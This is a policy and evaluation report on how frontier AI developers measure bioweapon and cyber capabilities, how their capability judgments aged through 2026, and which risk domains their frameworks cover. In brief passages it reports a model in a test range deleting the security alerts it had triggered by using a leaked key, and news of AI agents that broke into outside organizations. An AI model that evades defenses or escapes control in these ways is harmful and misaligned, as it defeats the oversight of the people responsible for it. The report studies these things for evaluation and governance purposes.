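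This is a fair criticism, but correcting the test might not have changed the decision. Anthropic treats good performance at sequence design as necessary but far from sufficient for a novel weapon, and Mythos 5.1 already outscored most of the human participants. Anthropic's case that the model stayed below CB-2 rested on the model's weak ideas and poor judgment, which the RNA test does not measure. Better elicitation during red-teaming would be more directly relevant to the decision.

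The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of independent checking. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers, such as those from autonomous behavior, but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside organization to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, question Anthropic and publish its own conclusion. SecureBio had done something similar for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

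This proposal would take far fewer resources than repeating the tests. It also suits this kind of evidence, because outsiders need to see the experts' comments to check a summary of them, whereas they can check a benchmark score by running the benchmark.

### Turning a description into a distance

Setting a pass mark on a substitute task gives the most definite answer. This method assumes that a model can't cross the threshold without the tested skill, so failing the task is evidence that the model hasn't crossed it. The table shows that Anthropic's pass marks for known biological weapons now provide little information.

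| Test | Mark | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus, task 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to acquire a virus, task 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (expert average) | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | 10 of 10 pathogens | 2 | 1 |

On the first task, Mythos 5 scored below both the mark and the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes this to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points, rather than to lower capability. Both models failed the DNA test, but that is not very reassuring either. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic scoring can reject designs that might work and accept some that would not.

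Small differences in score cannot rank the models reliably. On the original version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, although neither model had changed.

Once models routinely pass a mark, a developer can look for a finer measure. On the RNA test, Anthropic began to report the quality of a model's typical design as well as its best one, because this separated recent models more clearly. But it set no marks for the new measures, so they can show that one model is better than another but not how close either is to CB-2.

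Comparing the model with human specialists follows the wording of CB-2 more closely. On the red-teamers' scale, a 4 roughly matches the threshold, and the median biology rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2. The steps on the scale may not be equal, and a median can hide one field in which the model is far stronger, so this rating doesn't show that the model is halfway to the threshold. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

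The results of this method also depend on who takes part. Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model, so a panel of average specialists may underestimate how much it could help better ones. Human comparisons saturate more slowly than a fixed set of questions because experts can always try something harder. These comparisons can still reach a limit when graders can no longer find faults in the model's work, or when nobody can tell whether a new idea would work without testing it in a laboratory.

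Experts could instead estimate the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. A developer could compare the estimate with its break-even probability, and the experts could draw on evidence that no test captures. This approach assumes that the experts are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check their calibration for an event that has never been observed. Researchers could check related forecasts in Active Site's trial, where both superforecasters and biology experts expected far more novices to succeed than actually did.

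The way a developer combines experts' estimates can determine whether it adds safeguards. Suppose five experts put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The median is 5% and the mean is 11.6%. If the break-even probability is 10%, a developer using the mean would add the safeguards, but one using the median would not. The mean is the better guide to expected loss if all five experts deserve equal trust, but it depends heavily on the single estimate of 40%.

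Anthropic does not appear to have published probabilities of this kind for CB-2. It describes the risk in words, which are hard to compare. The notes *CB Threat Models* quote its April assessment that the risk from known weapons with Mythos Preview was "very low but not negligible". In June, Anthropic assessed the risk with Mythos 5 as "low but still not negligible". But it described its June analysis of known weapons as very similar to its earlier ones, so readers cannot tell whether the new wording means a higher risk.

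Trend extrapolation uses past models' results to predict when a later model will cross the threshold. It requires a measure that stays the same from model to model, a steady pace of progress and a known score that marks the threshold. Anthropic's biology evidence meets none of these conditions well. The planning exercises change, and the virology scores have been nearly flat since Mythos Preview scored 0.57. Extrapolating from those scores would suggest that progress had stopped, although red-teamers thought Mythos 5 was clearly better than its predecessors.

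Saturation is most misleading when tracking trends, because scores can level off near a test's practical limit even if models are still improving. A developer can still check whether each new model has overcome one of the weaknesses that kept the previous model below the threshold. This shows roughly whether models are getting closer to the threshold, and it is probably the most useful evidence available for CB-2, provided that the same experts examine successive models on at least some of the same tasks.

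### Safeguards in place of an answer

If a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may do better to work on safeguards than to keep debating how close the model is. Anthropic partly accepts this and says it may analyze a threshold in less detail when the safeguards for it are already in place, because whether the model has crossed it then matters less to the overall risk.

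With Mythos 5, the company went further and added safeguards for the CB-2 threshold, which it believed the model had not reached. Its plan for CB-2 is to extend existing protections to more uses of the model, and it did much of this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Formally classifying the model as CB-2 would have changed little about what the public could do with it, so a few more expert ratings would have had limited value for deciding on public access.

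But safeguards this broad make the model less useful. In most of Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answered the blocked questions, so biologists mostly got worse answers rather than none. Two months after the launch, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. To narrow a filter safely, a developer has to know which kinds of help are dangerous, and capability tests are one of the main ways to find out.

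Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. If Anthropic had relied only on the filters and stopped measuring capability, it could not have judged how much that gap mattered.

Filters also don't prevent theft. Anthropic concedes that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, though it did not think states were prioritizing this. It recommends that the whole industry secure models over CB-2 well enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but it does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally. Whether a model has reached CB-2 therefore still affects how urgently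 a company should improve its security, even if its filters are already strict.

Records of actual misuse cannot replace the tests. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that the biological misuse it had disrupted since December 2025 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos. Stricter filters on the stronger models may explain this, but those models were also newer, and Mythos was open only to vetted users. The finding is a reason to keep monitoring the weaker models, which people can use with fewer restrictions.

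The case for putting safeguards first is strongest at CB-1, where Anthropic has applied them since Opus 4 and another inconclusive test would change little. At CB-2, the company has adopted the less demanding safeguards, but the most demanding one, security against states, remains a goal. Until Anthropic meets that goal, it has good reason to keep running the slow human evaluations.

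## Cyber capability in 2025 and 2026: how old judgments went out of date

It is still a matter of judgment whether any Claude model has reached Anthropic's higher biological-weapons threshold. Developers' views on cyber capability changed much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI thought its models could not yet cause severe harm through cyberattacks, but by September 2026 it had designated one of its models, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. Several judgments that developers and government testers made in between lasted only a few months.

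### Little sign of danger in mid-2025

In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It expected systems that could pose such risks "soon" but gave no date.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May, set formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for cyber operations, which it listed for "ongoing assessment". Anthropic planned to consult experts and run tests before or after each release, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. It thought stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because the same abilities help defenders.

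In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and on cyber ranges, simulated networks where it has to link several steps into a complete attack. GPT-5 did about as well as the older o3 on the challenges and solved none of the five ranges without hints. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach its High capability threshold for cybersecurity, but noted that better tools might bring out considerably more capability.

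Within days, a security company reported that they did. XBOW sells an automated system for finding weaknesses in websites, with specialized tools and a coordinator that divides the work among many AI agents. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that replacing the system's previous models with GPT-5 raised its pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. With GPT-5, the system also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. XBOW was promoting its own product. Its figures also don't directly contradict OpenAI's comparison with o3, because XBOW's previous models came from Anthropic and Google. But they suggest that GPT-5 could do more than OpenAI's tests had shown.

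### From 27% to 76% in three months

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November.

The test seems to have been the same in both months. OpenAI revised its challenges in July, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists GPT-5 and later models as having run on the revised set. Both times, OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, so the scores are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model with an 11% chance per attempt would score about 76%, and one with a chance of just under 3% would score about 27%.

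The big difference was how long the models could work. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue a task across several context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), and its testers let the model use up to 10. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists better handling of long tasks among the main causes of the higher scores. The increase is real because this ability is part of the model, but it doesn't show that the model had almost three times as much hacking knowledge.

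The cyber ranges also showed a large improvement. GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which OpenAI reported results for both models, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all.

Irregular, which tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI, found no improvement. The model solved 26 of Irregular's 41 challenges, while GPT-5 had solved 29. Irregular had not had time to experiment much with multiple context windows. A developer relying on Irregular's results alone would have concluded that cyber capability had stalled.

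OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach the High threshold for cyber capability, but recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards and better elicitation by outside testers. OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Three weeks later, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

### The first model treated as High

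That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI could not be certain that the model had High capability, but it was the first to pass all of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", which are indicative scores on three tests.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench: attack flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
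| Cyber range scenarios passed | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to be High, and CVE-Bench is its test of consistency. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap between the two models' scores, 87% and 90%, is about three attempts out of 102. If OpenAI classified the models differently because of that test, it could almost as easily have classified the earlier one as High.

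The cyber range results are more convincing. In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, figure out how it worked and exploit a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. In another, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key that the testers had left in a log by mistake, and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. After OpenAI closed that loophole, the model failed the scenario, which was one of the hardest tests of evading defenses.

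OpenAI soon extended the High safeguards beyond coding models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model to have them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. The partners were meant to use it to secure important software. Some tests showed a much larger advance than others.

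| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench: 35 capture-the-flag challenges | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks | 15.2% | 84% |

The browser scores come from *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card. Anthropic gave the models 50 types of crash and five attempts to exploit each. The test left out some of the browser's protections, including the one that isolates the browser from the rest of the computer. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, but it still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those flaws.

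Anthropic also reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in real software and often built working attacks from them with little human help. In outside testing, it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenses. The model failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment.

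Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws that testers have already identified. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded across 21 organizations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software.

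### Who saw it coming

OpenAI's warnings were broadly right. In November 2025 it predicted that a model would be High in "the near future", and it treated one as High less than three months later. But "the near future" is too vague to test. OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-5.2-Codex, and could have kept using it for years without being proved wrong.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI described this as an upper bound on the doubling time and said that the report was not a forecast.

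By February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had internally revised its estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, from the published eight months to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend too. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months, so anyone who planned around the published figure would have expected tasks less than half as long as the revised estimate implied.

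Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected another developer to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

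This makes Anthropic's forecast look more wrong than it was. Epoch AI points out that some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests too close to saturation to show a difference. AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other cyber range.

### Why the estimates were too low

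Models did improve faster than AISI's first trend implied. AISI gives every model the same simple tools and the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so rising results on this test reflect better models rather than more generous testing. The February doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out of the calculation. But part of the revision may come from the choice of period. The published trend went back to early 2023, so averaging over that longer period could have hidden a recent acceleration. The new trend began in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared.

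Better elicitation also raised scores, sometimes when the model itself was no more capable. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about the same cyber capability as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Yet Irregular reported a 100% success rate for GPT-5.2 in simulated network attacks, up from 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the month before. It gave GPT-5.2 up to 1,000 turns per challenge, while GPT-5 had only 50 in August. Irregular may also have changed its challenges, but more generous testing probably explains much of the difference.

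Other tests left out much of what a real attack requires. A capture-the-flag challenge has a prepared solution and tests an isolated skill, while a real attacker has to choose targets, link many steps and avoid detection. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, although the newer model passed four more ranges. Two Anthropic models had identical Cybench scores but differed greatly in their ability to attack a browser. Someone who looked only at these challenges would have thought that progress had stopped, when the models were in fact becoming more dangerous.

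These causes overlap in the jump from 27% to 76%. OpenAI improved the model by training it to work for longer, and only testers who let it do so saw the improvement. Developers can account for faster growth by testing more often, but tests that allow too few turns or use the wrong tasks will keep giving false reassurance however often they are run.

### Which tests gave warning

OpenAI benefited from running the same fairly cheap tests on one model after another. GPT-5 failed every cyber range in August. If OpenAI had then waited six months to test again, the next model it tested would have been one that might be High. Testing in November gave it almost three months' notice, which it used to work on safeguards.

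OpenAI had an even earlier clue in August. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, solved a range scenario that the full model could not. OpenAI thought the full model probably failed because it typically ended its attempts sooner. Letting it work for longer might have revealed some of the later improvement.

Rare successes were also informative. Before Anthropic turned its Firefox work into a formal test, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, a success rate below 1%. Those two successes showed that the task was possible, which a developer would have missed if it reported only whether most attempts succeeded. The next model in the comparison succeeded routinely.

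Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, but it could notice the change because it kept testing. If it had waited to test cyber capability until someone defined a threshold, it would have had no earlier results to compare with Mythos Preview's. Its staff might still have noticed the change, since hacking depends on programming ability, which developers watch closely for commercial reasons.

### When a judgment should expire

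OpenAI may well have been right that the models it had in April 2025 could not pose severe cyber risk. But that finding went out of date as a guide to the danger from AI in general when developers built stronger models.

| Judgment | Made | Overtaken | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: its most advanced models cannot yet pose severe cyber risk | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute: task length doubles about every 8 months | November 2025 | February 2026 | 3 months |
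| OpenAI: its most capable cyber model is not High | November 2025 | February 2026 | Under 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute: task length doubles every 4.7 months | February 2026 | April 2026 | 2 months |

A developer can estimate how long a judgment will last if it measures capability by task length. Let h be the length of task that models can complete now, H the length that would indicate a threshold, d the doubling time, and e the factor by which better elicitation could lengthen h. Then

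Months until the threshold = d × log₂(H / (e × h))

Suppose models can complete one-hour tasks and the threshold corresponds to 16-hour tasks, four doublings away. Reaching it would take 32 months at eight months per doubling, or 19 months at 4.7 months per doubling. If better elicitation could also multiply the task length by seven, as more tokens did for the best models in AISI's experiment, only 5.6 months would remain at the faster rate. A model seven months ahead of the trend would then already be past the threshold.

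The figures are only illustrative, because no developer has defined its cyber threshold as a task length, and older models gained less from extra tokens. But they show how a margin of two and a half years can disappear under assumptions that all turned out to be realistic.

A reasonable rule is to let a "far from threshold" judgment expire after half the time calculated this way, assuming the fastest plausible growth and a generous allowance for elicitation. The other half leaves time for in-depth testing and safeguards. In the example, the judgment would last just under three months, about as long as most of the judgments in the table.

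The judgment should lapse sooner if a new frontier model appears, including a competitor's, or if a new tool lets an existing model work for much longer. It should also lapse when models saturate a test that supports it, or when a model succeeds even once at a task that all earlier models had failed. The developer doesn't need to order expert red-teaming every time a judgment expires. It can rerun the cheap tests with up-to-date tools and order an in-depth assessment if the results have changed, or if the tests can no longer detect a change.

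METR made a judgment of this kind about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, although it concerned AI research and models operating independently of humans. METR concluded that further development was unlikely to make those dangers possible within six months "absent a significant trend break". It estimated that the model could complete software tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, and thought that even the ability to complete 20-hour tasks would not be enough to create those dangers.

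METR stated the period and the numbers, so anyone can check the margin. Task length would have had to double about every 2.1 months from the central estimate to reach 20 hours within six months. But METR's 95% interval for the model ran up to 5 hours 50 minutes, and doubling every 3.4 months from there would have been enough. AISI puts the actual doubling time on METR's software tasks at 4.2 months, so the margin was much thinner at the top of the interval than at the central estimate.

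### How far the cyber record applies elsewhere

The three-month figure should not be applied to other domains without evidence. Software attacks are much quicker to check than laboratory work, so developers can more easily train models for them. Models might therefore improve more slowly in biology, or their progress there might be harder to see.

Cyber also attracts attention because it changed so quickly. A judgment that some danger was remote would be a much less interesting case if it had stayed correct for years. To estimate how often such judgments fail, researchers would need to list them across many domains before anyone knew which would hold.

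## Persuasion, nuclear risk and the case for testing every domain

Anthropic noticed the jump in Claude's cyber ability partly because it had kept testing that domain despite having no formal threshold for it. Developers have given other domains much less attention. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics. Two later documents, the EU's code of practice for AI developers and a template from METR, instead set a minimum level of testing, called baseline coverage, for every listed domain, however remote its threshold seems.

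### How OpenAI chooses its domains

OpenAI tests every covered model for a danger only if the danger meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** a frontier model could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
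- **Net new:** people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could put it right.

Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the framework. OpenAI dropped it on the grounds that the framework covers only severe harms as defined above, but did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. It added that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling the source of content. It said it would handle the rest through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

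OpenAI probably dropped persuasion because of how it defined severe harm. A model that swung an election might kill nobody, and its effects would build up slowly. But the first framework's Critical level described a much stronger ability, to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could do this to soldiers or laboratory staff might well cause thousands of deaths. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected OpenAI's argument for this reason, though he agreed that persuasion also needs a response from society. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its research list, as it did with nuclear weapons, but left it out altogether.

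OpenAI had different reasons for moving the nuclear weapons domain. It promised to prioritize research on nuclear risks, which it thinks are probably much more severe than radiological ones. But the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Building one also requires fissile material, specialized equipment and ballistics, which a model cannot supply.

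These reasons don't apply well to radiological weapons. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no fissile material or secret design. In Amazon's trial of written attack plans, which covered four domains, the model gave non-experts a confirmed material gain only for radiological weapons. This suggests that nuclear and radiological weapons need separate decisions. It doesn't prove that OpenAI chose wrongly, since the participants built nothing and a dirty bomb might kill far fewer than thousands of people.

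For topics on the research list, OpenAI commits to developing threat models (accounts of how the harm could happen), improving its measurement methods and sharing summaries where feasible. It does not commit to testing each new model's capability. OpenAI checks whether its models refuse dangerous questions about weapons, but refusals reveal little about a model's capability.

The measurability criterion can also keep a domain off the list for a long time. Developers learn to measure an ability mostly by trying to test it, and they have less reason to try if no rule requires a result.

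### Other companies' choices

Anthropic left persuasion out of its May 2025 policy, too. It recognized the potential risk and was consulting experts, but believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. That policy's weapons thresholds covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, do not.

By contrast, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. They said it built on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

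Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still marks this manipulation threshold as exploratory. Google argues that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so the model's weights don't need very costly protection. OpenAI made a similar point about society's role when it dropped the domain, but Google kept the domain in its assessments and used the point to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

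| Domain | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research list | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Ongoing assessment | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Removed | Left out | Exploratory threshold |

A threshold matters because it leads to tests. Google now checks for manipulation in its full assessment of each new frontier model. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the company's critical levels.

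OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in the document that explains how it complies with Californian and EU law. That document uses a much lower bar for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for each of the document's other three categories and sets three levels of capability for each, but does neither for manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

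This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign may involve thousands of accounts and last for months, which a test of single conversations cannot reproduce. Monitoring also shows what people try to do with the model. However, monitoring finds a problem only after people have started using the model, and it does not work once a developer has published the weights.

Research on persuasion gives another reason to test before release. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

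Changing an opinion on a survey is much less serious than the harm that Google's threshold describes. But if persuasive ability depends more on extra training than on model size, a developer cannot safely infer that ability from general benchmarks, and a test of the standard model may understate what a modified version could do. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticized the company's revised framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

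### The four risks in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies can meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the law.

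By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that deals with testing. Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
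- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios, gather outside information, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be.

Signatories to the Code then define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may use a different standard if such levels are unsuitable for a risk, but not for the four listed risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework left dangers that nobody could measure off its list of tracked domains, whereas the Code requires signatories to find a way to measure manipulation.

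OpenAI's public framework seems to fall short of this because it has no levels for manipulation. The unpublished version may contain more, since the Code lets companies publish a summary and give the full version only to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules.

One weakness of the Code's list is that it groups nuclear weapons with three other kinds of weapon as a single risk, so a company could set its levels using only biology and chemistry. In OpenAI's scheme, the two upper levels for this category mention only biological and chemical threats. To get around the secrecy problem, the Code suggests testing models on harmless or unclassified tasks that stand in for classified ones.

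The Code is more flexible about how deeply signatories test for a risk than about which risks they cover. It calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and signatories don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. They may also use less advanced methods if those can conclusively rule out the risk. Between full assessments, they need only run automated tests, at points they set by time, training computation or stage of development. They must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests in that assessment.

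### When a model counts as similar to a safe one

Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
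3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more, judged separately for each risk:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. On light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger, every score is equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
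3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

Companies must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons. If the reference model loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the work they skipped.

A model that qualifies does not need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the updated report it would otherwise send the AI Office every six months on its most capable models. The company must still assess all four risks itself. It can also go without outside testing if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

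These conditions are stricter than the general judgment Anthropic relied on for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, that neither model advanced the frontier. With Claude Mythos 5 as the reference model, Sonnet 5's virology score would easily qualify. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, so Anthropic would have to argue that the difference was negligible or did not matter for the risk.

The exemption has a gap for older models. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having had the full assessment, even if its developer never tested it for manipulation. The gap matters little for new frontier models, which score higher than those older ones on general benchmarks. It could matter more for smaller models, and for any risk that lacks a good benchmark, because a comparison on a poor benchmark is weak evidence.

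### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrections. It can also restrict access to the EU market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

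The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Euronews reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies.

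*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal cases that month or in January. These would again concern the escaped agents. Nobody has reported a case against a company for neglecting manipulation or nuclear risk, so it remains unclear how strictly the AI Office will enforce the four-risk minimum.

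It has few people to do so. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. With four risks each, that makes 20 to 60 combinations of company and risk, or 0.6 to 1.8 staff members for each, and fewer if each company's models are counted separately. The same experts wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people.

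### METR's minimum for developers behind the frontier

METR designed a cheaper minimum for companies whose models are well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, a developer may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below set limits on benchmarks of general ability.
- It scores below set limits on low-cost benchmarks for dangerous weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
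- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in, but recommends setting them well below the scores of human experts and of the leading models of early 2024. The template lists scores for comparison, such as 38% for the average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for GPT-4o on one test of laboratory protocols.

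If the model exceeds any limit, or if the developer has used special biological data, the developer begins fuller tests. These tests may include an uplift trial, in which people without technical expertise attempt safe tasks that resemble weapons work. The developer repeats the fuller tests every six months and whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, the same intervals Anthropic used until 2026.

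The check on training data covers a case that the general benchmarks would miss. A small model trained on genetic sequences might do badly at mathematics and general knowledge and still be useful for designing a virus. Even the biology benchmarks might not reveal this, since their questions are mostly about laboratory methods. A developer can do the check with almost no effort, because it knows what data it used.

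Requiring a model to pass every test also produces more false alarms. If each of the eight benchmarks in METR's example had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did so. That may be acceptable for a developer that releases few models, but it is also a reason to choose a few informative tests for each domain over many weak ones.

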